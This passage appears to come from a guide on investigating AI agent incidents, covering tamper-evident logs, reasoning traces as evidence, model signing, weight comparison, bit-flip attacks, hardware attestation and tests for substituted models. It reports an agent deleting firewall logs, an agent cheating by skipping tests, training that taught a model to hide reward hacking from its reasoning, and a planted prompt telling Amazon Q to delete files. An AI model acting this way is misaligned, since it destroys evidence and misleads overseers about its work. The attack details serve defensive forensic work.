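Anyone who can edit a log can remove the evidence of an attack. In one scenario from the Australian guidance, an insider asks an agent that updates software to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them.

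A company can also make later edits detectable by linking the entries in a hash chain. For each new entry, the logging program computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, H is a hash function, and || joins two pieces of text end to end. The program joins the previous entry's hash to the new entry and hashes the result, starting from an agreed value, h₀. Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point. At regular intervals, the program sends the latest hash to a place that an intruder on the company's systems cannot change, such as a server run by another firm.

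Suppose the ticket did contain the planted sentence, and the attacker later deletes that sentence from the log. The example below uses three entries and invented hashes, shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Hash when written | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| e₁: Session s-77 submits request r-581 | h₁ = 7c1a | 7c1a |
| e₂: The agent reads ticket 8820 (planted sentence later removed) | h₂ = e09d | 41b6 |
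| e₃: The model asks to close region North | h₃ = 5f32 | c8a7 |

If the attacker changes only the text of e₂, an investigator who recomputes the hashes gets 41b6 where the log has e09d. The attacker could also replace the stored hashes to make the log consistent again. The log would then end in c8a7, but the outside copy of the latest hash would still be 5f32. With a sound hash function, the attacker has no practical way to find a different text for e₂ that produces the original hash.

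The outside copy proves that something changed, but it doesn't restore the missing sentence. If the attacker has replaced all the stored hashes, it doesn't show which entry changed either. More frequent outside copies narrow this down, because the log is intact up to the last copy that still matches. They also leave fewer recent entries that an attacker can rewrite before the next copy goes out.

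The chain cannot reveal an entry that was false when the program wrote it. If a thief signs in with m.lind's password, the log will record that m.lind signed in. Compromised agent software could also omit the planted sentence when it first records the ticket, and the hashes would still match. An investigator would need a separate record, such as the ticketing system's own copy of the message, to discover the omission.

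### Reasoning traces as evidence of motive

A reasoning trace can be strong evidence when it describes a plan that the agent then carries out. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI agent that cheated in an evaluation by skipping tests of its code, and whose trace showed this strategy. When a trace doesn't mention something, the omission is much harder to interpret, because models often leave out things that influenced them.

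To measure how often a model's reasoning trace discloses what influenced its answer, researchers usually add a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the trace mentions it. A study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, later tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

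An investigator can use these rates to estimate roughly how much a trace's silence about outside influence lowers the probability that there was one. If a planted influence and an ordinary error seem equally likely at first, and the model mentions such influences 39.7% of the time, silence lowers the probability of a planted influence from 50% to about 38%. At a rate of 89.9%, it falls to about 9%. An investigator will rarely know which rate applies, since a hint in an exam question is different from an instruction in a customer's ticket. The measurements are also uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart.

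Whether a reasoning trace mentions an influence also depends on where the influence came from. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested 15 models with cues that expressed a preference, either in a user's message or in the result of a tool call. Under the default system prompt, every model's traces were less likely to mention acting on the preference when it came from a tool. This is a problem for investigators, because an instruction planted in a ticket, web page or document normally arrives through a tool.

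A direct order may be easier to detect than misleading information. In tests of seven models, *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) found that explicit instructions were fairly visible in the traces, even when the model had orders to conceal its reason, and that influences without explicit instructions were harder to find. A planted sentence that orders the agent to close every account might therefore show up in the trace, while a false policy stating that the company closes accounts by region might not. Young describes another study, in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles and mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An attacker could exploit this by making the planted text look like useful guidance.

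The contents of a trace may also be wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used grade-school maths problems to show that a model can give the right answer after a trace with an invalid derivation. Even when the trace is necessary for the answer, it can misrepresent how to reach it. Anthropic relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs in its cybersecurity incidents and later revised its account, which suggests that similar mistakes can occur in real investigations.

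Many operators never receive the full reasoning trace. Gruber and Hilgert note that the providers of Claude and Gemini return a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted version that the operator cannot read. They found Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries detailed and useful, but an investigator who has only a summary cannot tell whether a missing detail was absent from the model's reasoning or left out of the summary. The explanation in the final answer is a poor substitute for the trace. In a keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the answers.

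Training can make reasoning traces less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

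In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning it. An investigator who read only the later traces might have concluded that the model had become more honest. Investigators should therefore ask the developer whether training ever penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning before they treat a trace that doesn't mention hacking as evidence of an innocent error.

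## Checking weights, settings and code against their provenance records

Logs can't rule out a cause inside the model, so an investigator also has to check whether the system ran the software the operator had approved. For the weights, the basic test is to hash the deployed files and compare the results with hashes that the model's publisher signed before the incident. Only someone who holds the files can do this, so suppose the company with the €40,000 payment had downloaded an open-weight model and was running it on its own server.

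### How a publisher signs a model

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a standard format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a procedure that goes roughly like this:

1. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder. Besides the weights, the folder usually contains configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model reads.
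2. The program writes a manifest, which lists each file's path next to its hash.
3. It signs the whole manifest with the publisher's private key. Anyone who later changes, adds or removes an entry invalidates the signature.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model itself stays as it was.

To verify the model, the investigator's program hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

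A thief who steals the private key can sign anything. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces this risk by avoiding long-lived keys. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how the publisher logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs the files. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log. After an incident, investigators can use the log to date the signature. If a thief used the publisher's login to sign a doctored model, the log would also contain an entry that the publisher didn't recognise.

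The investigator has to specify whose signature to expect. IBM, which signs its Granite models, tells users to check for a particular IBM address. Without that check, an intruder could replace the model and sign the replacement under another name, and it would still pass verification.

### What a match and a mismatch prove

A match proves that the files are the ones the signer hashed, and that the signer controlled the expected key or account. It therefore rules out a later replacement or edit of those files. It does not prove that the server had loaded them when it made the payment, or that the model was sound when it was signed. If an attacker poisoned the training data in March and the publisher signed the finished model in April, every later check would succeed.

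The manifest may also leave things out. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses a template, the text that software wraps around a user's message before the model receives it. Signing the weights did not prevent the attack, because the signature did not cover the template. Signing the entire bundle and verifying it whenever the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers on open model-sharing sites rarely do that.

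A hash mismatch does not by itself prove an attack, since the company could have installed a newer release or failed to finish a download. IBM warns users to check that they have fetched all the large files and have not added or changed anything in the folder. The hash also does not show how much changed, because one altered bit and a completely different model would both produce an unrelated hash. To learn more, the investigator needs a clean copy of the weights as well as their hashes.

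### Comparing the weights layer by layer

Each layer of a model contains several large tables of weights. The investigator matches the tables in the deployed model with those in the clean copy, sets aside the pairs with equal hashes, and subtracts the rest:

Δ = W(deployed) − W(reference)

The pattern of the differences suggests what kind of change somebody made, or what kind of accident occurred:

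| Cause | Where the weights differ | Size of the differences | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format conversion | Almost everywhere | Small, as expected from rounding | Repeating the conversion gives the same file |
| Authorised fine-tune | Throughout the layers that the company trained | Usually small, with a regular structure | A training record and an approval |
| Targeted edit | Often one layer or a few rows | Large enough to change particular answers | A change in behaviour that benefits someone |
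| Random corruption | Scattered values with no common function | From negligible to enormous | Hardware error logs |

Fine-tuning can be easy to recognise. Many companies use low-rank adaptation, which limits the change in each table of weights to the product of two much smaller tables, Δ = BA. A rank-16 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 table may change nearly 17 million weights, but only 131,072 numbers determine all the changes. Rounding or random corruption would be extremely unlikely to produce that structure.

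But an intruder can fine-tune a model with the same method. The comparison would then show that somebody had trained the model further, and the investigator would need the company's records to find out whether anybody had authorised it.

Format conversion often complicates provenance checks. Publishers sign the original weights, but people who run models on their own machines often use a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Someone other than the publisher usually makes that copy, and its hash never matches the original's. The investigator can try to repeat the conversion and compare the result with the copy. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly, and only 19 stated which release of the conversion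 software was used.

Liu and Tsai then tried it on four repositories with unusually good records. Using only the published information, they couldn't reproduce any of the 4-bit files they tested. They also needed to know how many bits the publisher had used for each table, and whether the software had rounded once or twice when it multiplied two numbers and added a third. With both details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly (the eight included 8-bit versions). These details would be easy to publish, so the failure has more to do with record-keeping than with quantization itself.

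If the conversion can't be repeated exactly, the sizes of the differences can still help distinguish tampering from rounding. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, converting on another kind of machine changed 0.22% of the 4-bit weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in the same table. Moving a stored weight to the next available value changed it by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly twenty times as much. Liu and Tsai could therefore detect tampering spread evenly over 0.2% of the weights, even without knowing which of several machines had made the file. About two million altered weights, just under that limit, could pass as rounding differences.

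An attacker who picks the right weights needs to change far fewer of them. In another test, Liu and Tsai slightly altered the row of numbers that represents a single word, and the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical tests detected the edit. The editing method failed on one of the three prompts they tried, but the result still shows that a normal-looking distribution of differences can't rule out a targeted edit, so an exact match is needed.

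Checking a random sample of the weights is also risky. If an attacker has altered m of a model's N blocks of weights and the investigator checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one altered block is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten altered blocks in a large model, the investigator would have to check about 26% of the model for a 95% chance of finding one. With a single altered block, it would take 95% of the model.

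A full comparison can be slow when the weights fill hundreds of gigabytes. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) narrows the search by running the clean and suspect models on the same inputs, finding the block of layers where their internal values diverge, and comparing hashes within that block to locate the altered weight and bit. Without a clean copy, it strengthens and weakens each block's contribution and measures how much the model's errors change, which can identify a damaged block but not the altered weight. Both methods were designed for accidental or destructive damage and could miss a careful edit that has no effect when the model runs on the test inputs, so the full comparison is worth the time when an attack is suspected.

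### Bits flipped by a fault or by an attacker

Random-looking corruption is the hardest result to interpret, because an attacker can cause it too. Memory chips store bits as electric charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of memory so rapidly that charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. The attacker needs to run a program on the same machine, but doesn't need permission to open the model's files.

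The bit flips occur in the working copy of the weights in the graphics processor's memory, so the file on disk can still match its signature. Restarting the model loads a clean copy and destroys the evidence. An investigator who suspects bit flips has to copy the weights from that memory before restarting the model, if the operator has tools that can do so.

These attacks have improved quickly. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) produced only eight bit flips in the part of an NVIDIA A6000's memory that it targeted, although a single flip could reduce an image-recognition model's accuracy by 56% to 80%. A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPU models. Both flip counts are with memory error correction switched off.

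Error correction on these processors can repair one flipped bit in each group of 16 bytes and detect two. When Lin and colleagues switched it on, their A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped the processor until somebody reset it. They also found one triple flip that the hardware treated as a single error and corrected wrongly, which left the data corrupt without causing a crash.

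Such errors are very rare in ordinary use. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports 32 double-bit errors in 855 days on a supercomputer with 848 processors of the same generation, an average of one per installed processor every 62 years. But these errors were concentrated on six processors, and most occurred during initial testing. For another kind of memory error, a single processor produced 99% of nearly 39,000 cases. A processor that produces errors every hour is therefore either under attack or defective, and the error rate alone doesn't show which.

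A few other things can help:

- **The hardware.** The 2026 attack worked on four workstation processors with one type of memory. It failed on the processors that Lin and colleagues tested with high-bandwidth memory, which is common in data centres.
- **Who else was using the machine.** A Rowhammer attacker must run code there. If errors stop when another customer's program ends and don't return in a test with nobody else present, an attack becomes more likely. A defective chip will often keep failing.
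- **Error counters.** A sudden increase in corrected errors can be a sign of hammering. Lin and colleagues warn that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and that silent corruption doesn't trigger the processor's replacement of bad memory rows.
- **The positions of the flips.** An attacker gains most from flipping bits in a few sensitive tables, while a fault has no reason to favour them.

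Quantized models keep a few small tables at high precision, and Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) attacked these tables in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*. In simulations where every flip landed in a target table, the attack reduced ten models to guessing in at least 81.5% of runs, usually with 24 flips or fewer. A flip at a random position almost always lands in the other tables, where it usually does little damage. In one image-recognition model, a single flip in a high-precision table cut accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with zero for a flip elsewhere.

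If the sensitive tables hold 0.2% of a model's bits, the probability that three independent random flips would all land there is 0.002³, or eight in a billion. This figure can overstate the evidence for an attack for two reasons. A single failing row of memory can corrupt several neighbouring values, so the flips may not be independent. The investigator is also examining this model because it failed, and random flips that make a model fail are much more likely than average to be in a sensitive place. One flip in a sensitive table is therefore weak evidence of an attack, but several flips in different sensitive tables, far apart in physical memory and with no harmless flips elsewhere, would be strong evidence.

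Severe damage also does little to distinguish an attack from a fault, because random bit flips can cause it. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), random flips caused a catastrophic failure in 26 of 500 trials on a small language model. The damage depends heavily on which bit flips. In *RangeGuard* (2026), errors in the exponent bits, which set a number's scale, caused catastrophic failures at an error rate ten million times lower than the one at which errors in the other bits began to reduce accuracy significantly.

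A precise change in behaviour is more suspicious than severe damage. A fault could easily explain why an altered model wrote nonsense, but a random fault would be a very poor explanation if the model handled every invoice properly except those from one supplier, whose bills it paid without checking.

A processor can also compute wrong answers from intact weights. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent faults in the logic of an NVIDIA data-centre processor. About half the corrupted outputs were zeros, fewer than 40% of the remaining bit-flip errors involved just one bit, and the errors often recurred at regular intervals in memory. Such a pattern would point to a defective processor. Checking the stored weights against their records would not reveal the fault, because it corrupts only the results, so the investigator would have to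 repeat the calculation on another processor.

### Records of how the model and its software were made

After finding an unexpected change, the investigator needs to know who made it and whether they had permission. Several kinds of provenance record can help.

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of a system's parts, such as the original model, the datasets used for fine-tuning and the surrounding software, ideally with a version and a hash for each. It can reveal a component that nobody approved. But Sharif notes in a draft proposal for an internet standard that the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, describe a model's origins without cryptographic verification. Unless somebody signs the inventory separately, an intruder who can edit it can add the unapproved component to the list.

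Signed build records are harder to falsify. In-toto is a format for signed statements about each step in making software, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out what those statements should cover. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record identifies the system that did the build, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of everything it used. For a fine-tuned model, a company could record the hashes of the original weights, the training data and the resulting model. If the deployed model's hash matched the recorded result, the investigator would know which training run had produced it. If it didn't, the authorised fine-tune would not fully explain how the deployed model differed from the original.

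Publishers can sign datasets too. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) recommends storing a dataset's hash in a signed credential, or listing each file when there are many. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* presents this as a way to detect poisoning, but the method can only detect changes made after signing.

For code and written settings, the most useful record is often the repository history. Git, the usual software for this, stores each saved change as a "commit" whose hash depends on the previous commit. Anyone with an independent copy can therefore detect whether the history has been rewritten, as with the hash-chained logs described earlier. The author's name on a commit is less reliable, because Git lets people enter any name. A signed commit, or the hosting site's record of which account uploaded it, is better evidence of who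 made a change.

By 2026 some large publishers had adopted model signing, but checking lagged behind. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue, and HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OpenSSF standard, says that Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that operators still had to verify downloaded models manually, although Red Hat distributes a tool that can check a model before a server starts using it. Records of conversions are much worse, as the 198 repositories show. An investigator in 2026 may well find a signature for the original model but no reliable record of how it was changed afterwards.

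### Grok and Amazon Q

According to xAI, Grok's two best-known failures both came from the instructions the model received. Investigators would not have found the cause by checking the model's weights, even with a complete set of signatures for them.

The "white genocide" replies mentioned earlier began on X on 14 May 2025. The next day, xAI said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, bypassing the company's review process. The public replies fit this explanation quite well because they started suddenly, kept returning to one subject, and stopped within hours.

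Outsiders had to take xAI's word for the rest. The company did not name the person who changed the prompt or publish the altered version, and it began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub only after the incident. It promised measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which suggests that an insider was responsible. But outsiders could not rule out an intruder with an employee's login, so they could not tell whether the system had been compromised.

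In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed a faulty update and said the underlying language model was not the cause. According to xAI, the update was live for 16 hours and restored old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. It said this led Grok to answer extremist posts with extremist replies.

Outsiders could check slightly more than in May, because the prompt repository now existed. Its history showed that xAI had recently told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and had removed this line on 8 July, the day of the worst posts. But xAI blamed other instructions, in code it had not published. The public record therefore supported the general idea that Grok's instructions were at fault, but did not confirm which instruction caused the posts. Nor could anyone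 outside xAI verify its description of the May incident as an unauthorised act or the July update as a mistake.

The Amazon Q case left much better evidence. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant, and its extension for the editor Visual Studio Code has a public repository. On 13 July 2025, an attacker added code to the repository that would start the assistant with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the code in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. The news site 404 Media reported the attack on 23 July, and Amazon withdrew the version.

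Anyone could read the malicious change and see when it had entered the repository. Its explicit instructions to delete everything left little doubt that somebody had deliberately tampered with the software. But the repository's history did not identify the person behind the account, and it had been public for ten days before the attack became news. Checking an installed copy against Amazon's official release would not have revealed the malicious code, because the official release contained it too.

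Amazon's explanation of how the attacker got in was harder to check from outside. The company blamed an overly permissive access token in its build system. It also said that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running and that no customer's resources had changed. Programmers could look for the error in the published code, but the only evidence that customers were unaffected was Amazon's statement and any logs customers had kept.

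## Establishing which model produced the output

Even if the weights on the server match their signature, a different model may have written the order for the €40,000 payment. An intruder could have changed the address the assistant's software sends its requests to. If the company rents its model from a provider, the provider may have updated it without notice, sent some requests to a cheaper model, or served a compressed copy.

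An AI service's answers often differ from those of the advertised model even without an intruder. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and the answers from 11 did not match those produced by the published weights. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. In 11 of 24 cases, the answers most resembled those of a model other than the one advertised. One reseller's "GPT-4o mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

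The quality of the answers is a poor guide to which model wrote them. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored within two percentage points of the real GPT-4o mini. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service but about 37% through three resellers. An identification test still matched all three resellers' versions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Zhang and colleagues could not establish why their scores were lower.

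A bug in the serving software can also make the right model behave like a different one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault at Anthropic that stopped its software from choosing the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) for weeks. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

### Attestation by the hardware

The most direct evidence is a statement that the hardware signed while the model was running. This requires a trusted execution environment, which runs a program in encrypted memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) and *EnclaveX* (2026) describe the main steps for Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics processors:

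1. When the protected virtual machine starts, the Intel processor computes a measurement, essentially a hash, of the software it loads.
2. The graphics processor starts in a confidential mode and creates a signing key. It signs the public half of that key with an identity key built into the chip.
3. Each processor produces a signed report. Intel's covers the virtual machine, and NVIDIA's covers the graphics processor and its mode.
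4. The customer checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers and that the measurement matches the approved software.

These reports cover the weights only if the measured software hashes the model while loading it and includes the hash. To link the report to the payment, the software would also have to sign the tool call together with the context window and settings, and somebody would have to save the signature. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives a computing overhead of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

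Several attacks have weakened this kind of proof. In one, called TEE.fail, researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign the reports. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker with those keys can compromise NVIDIA's attestation and run AI workloads without any of the protections. Intel (2025) considers such physical attacks outside the scope of what its technology protects against.

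In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a cheap device that an attacker can install in minutes. It drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. They used it to forge attestation reports on Intel's system. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a forgery on AMD's system that needs only software, but the attacker must control the hypervisor, the program that manages a machine's virtual machines.

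A genuine attestation report can also come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers an attack in which a customer verifies a legitimate server but sends the data to a malicious one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations endorse their own machines, so that an attacker who has extracted keys from another machine can't impersonate them.

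How much these attacks matter depends on the suspect. A thief who broke in over the internet probably couldn't attach a device to the memory, so a valid report is still good evidence that such a thief didn't substitute the model. It is weaker evidence when the suspect is a provider that owns the machines and wants to hide its use of a cheaper model, or an intruder who had taken over the hypervisor on a vulnerable AMD server.

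### Why the same input can give different outputs

Without attestation, an investigator can run the same input through a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers, though they can differ even when the same model produced both.

By design, models usually choose each token partly at random, and the investigator can repeat those choices only with the same random seed and sampling settings.

The second is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A model performs billions of such additions, and their order can depend on the type of processor and on the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. A tiny difference can change one token, which may change everything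 after it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Qwen3-235B received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

Operators can now remove most of this variation on fixed hardware by using calculations whose order doesn't depend on the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving models, have adopted this approach. *LLM-42* generates text in the normal way, checks it with a consistent calculation, and goes back if the two disagree. *Vosti* (2026) produces bit-for-bit identical results across different batch sizes and ways of dividing the prompt. It runs about as fast as ordinary systems when the work is mostly generating text.

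If the company had used such a system and kept the full input, settings and seed, the investigator could expect an exact match. But the operator has to switch the system on before the incident, and a different processor may still give slightly different results. The investigator therefore usually needs a test that tolerates small differences.

### Checking a recorded output against a trusted copy

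*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves a small fingerprint of a model's internal calculations while the model writes. After every 32 tokens, the method takes the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and encodes them in 258 bytes. To check the fingerprint, a verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model and compares its values with the saved ones. This is much faster than generating the answer again, because the copy can process all the tokens at once.

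For the usual 16-bit format, Ong and colleagues reject a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 values have a different exponent, or if the remaining digits differ too much. Honest runs on different processors and with different software had at most 28 mismatches, while answers written by another model had at least 125. The test also detected changes to the prompt, which caused at least 67 mismatches even when the change was a short instruction to praise tacos. It made no errors in the main experiments. An investigator could therefore use it to check for a secretly edited system prompt as well as a replaced model.

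Small changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues say that the test could miss slight fine-tuning or minor prompt changes, and that 8-bit calculations are close to the limit of what it can distinguish. It might well also miss an intruder's careful edit to a few weights.

A matching fingerprint also doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write anything, feed it through the right model, and save the resulting values. An intruder with the weights could do the same after editing a transcript. Sending each fingerprint promptly to outside storage would make later edits detectable, as with hash-chained logs.

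Karvonen and colleagues' own main method, Token-DiFR, needs only the text, the full input, the sampling settings and the seed. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to the model's score for each candidate and taking the highest total. The seed determines the random numbers, so the verifier can add the same ones to the trusted copy's scores. For each recorded token, the verifier computes

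gap = (score + noise of the copy's choice) − (score + noise of the recorded token)

with the noise scaled by the temperature. If the copy chooses the recorded token, the gap is zero. If the totals are 5.1 for "approve" and 5.0 for the recorded "reject", rounding could easily explain the difference. A gap of 4 would be much harder to explain that way.

More than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Subtler changes, such as compressing the key-value cache to 8 bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. In tests on one model that pooled results from different processors, the basic method couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, but it could when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

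The number of tokens matters because an incident may involve very little text. The payment order might be only 50 tokens long. That could be enough to reveal a completely different model, but to detect a subtle change the investigator would have to combine many of the assistant's outputs. The result would then apply to the whole batch, not specifically to the payment order.

Another version of the method, Activation-DiFR, saves compressed internal values, as TOPLOC does, and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. Cryptographic proofs of the whole calculation would be stronger, but they are far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such system would take 23 days to produce a proof for a 2,000-token answer.

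### Choosing how much difference to tolerate

A simplified test shows the trade-off. Suppose the investigator checks 200 tokens and counts how many differ from the trusted copy's choices. With the right model, each token has a 2% chance of differing because of rounding. With a slightly altered model, the chance is 5%. If the tokens are independent, the error rates are:

| Report a substitution if | False alarms with the right model | Missed substitutions |
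|---|---|---|
| More than 6 tokens differ | 10.9% | 12.4% |
| More than 8 tokens differ | 2.0% | 32.7% |
| More than 10 tokens differ | 0.3% | 58.3% |

A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer honest providers but misses more substitutions. Testing more text reduces both kinds of error. With 1,000 tokens and a threshold of 33, both error rates would be below 1%. Token-DiFR does better than this count because it also uses the size of each gap.

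The investigator should choose the threshold before testing the output from the incident, using honest runs on the same kinds of hardware and software that the provider used. If the honest runs vary less than the provider's system does, an innocent provider may fail the test. If too many of them come from unusual systems, the test may miss a real substitution.

### Testing a service from outside

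Many investigators have no saved fingerprints or seeds and can only send prompts to the service. Gao and colleagues' test compares the service's answers with those from a trusted copy. The investigator collects several answers to each prompt from both and measures how similar they are, position by position. The test statistic is roughly

D = similarity within the service's answers + similarity within the copy's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

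If the averages were 0.30, 0.30 and 0.22, D would be 0.16. If both groups came from the same model, D would be close to zero. To see how large D could be by chance, the investigator can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the groups and recalculate D.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each side, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It detected every swap between unrelated models but only about three-quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models. It was also much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Each audit of a commercial service cost less than $1.

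Zhang and colleagues checked the method on six services they had set up, three with a substituted model. It wrongly flagged the other three in 4.7% of tests and missed the substitutions in 18.7%. LLMmap, which sends prepared questions and looks for the known model with the most similar answers, had error rates of 3% and 5%. *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limits of a model's knowledge and compares a reseller with the official service, so it also works for models whose weights are secret. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and flagged none of the 16 controls.

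These tests provide weaker evidence when a provider substitutes another model for only some requests. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) calculate how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, adjust for the provider's likely temperature, and count the answers that are still very improbable. When another model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In their main comparison on short answers, adapted versions of two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', never detected it.

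The previous release of the same model was the hardest to detect. In one setting, Mei and colleagues' method detected it at most 7% of the time, even when that release answered a quarter of 400 requests. Silent updates may be similarly hard to detect, because the old and new versions may be just as similar.

Ordinary settings can also cause false alarms. When Mei and colleagues did their comparison runs without the settings that discourage repetition, they wrongly flagged the developer's own service in 27% of audits. Another service, which openly adds its own system prompt, failed 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones. A failed test therefore shows that the set-up differs from what was expected, but the model's weights may still be the right ones.

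*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that a dishonest reseller might recognise test prompts and send only those to the real model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) makes a similar point about the carefully designed prompts that LLMmap uses. Prompts that resemble the company's normal traffic are harder to recognise as tests.

The bigger problem for an investigator is that these tests examine the service as it is now. A provider that replaced the model on Tuesday and restored it on Wednesday would pass a test on Friday. Mei and colleagues' calculation needs only prompts, answers and a copy of the claimed model, so an investigator could try it on saved transcripts. But it would show only that some answers probably came from another model, not whether the payment order was among them.

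### Testing whether one model descends from another

Sometimes the investigator finds an unfamiliar model. It could be an authorised but undocumented fine-tune of the approved model, or an unrelated model that an intruder installed. A lineage test estimates whether one model was derived from another. If it identifies the parent, the investigator can use the parent as a reference for comparing the weights layer by layer.

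Comparing two models' weights can show very reliably whether one descends from the other. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) remove the patterns that training tends to produce in any model of the same design and compare what remains. On small neural networks and GPT-2 models, their score perfectly separated descendants from unrelated models, even after fine-tuning, quantization or pruning (removing some of the weights). In a test involving LLaMA-2, it also correctly classified ten public models, three related and seven unrelated.

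The score also separated descendants from distilled models, which learn to imitate another model's answers without inheriting its weights. But it works only on models with compatible designs, and it is symmetric, so it can't show which model came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) addresses the order of descent. One intended use is to check whether a contractor hired to fine-tune a model started from the specified one.

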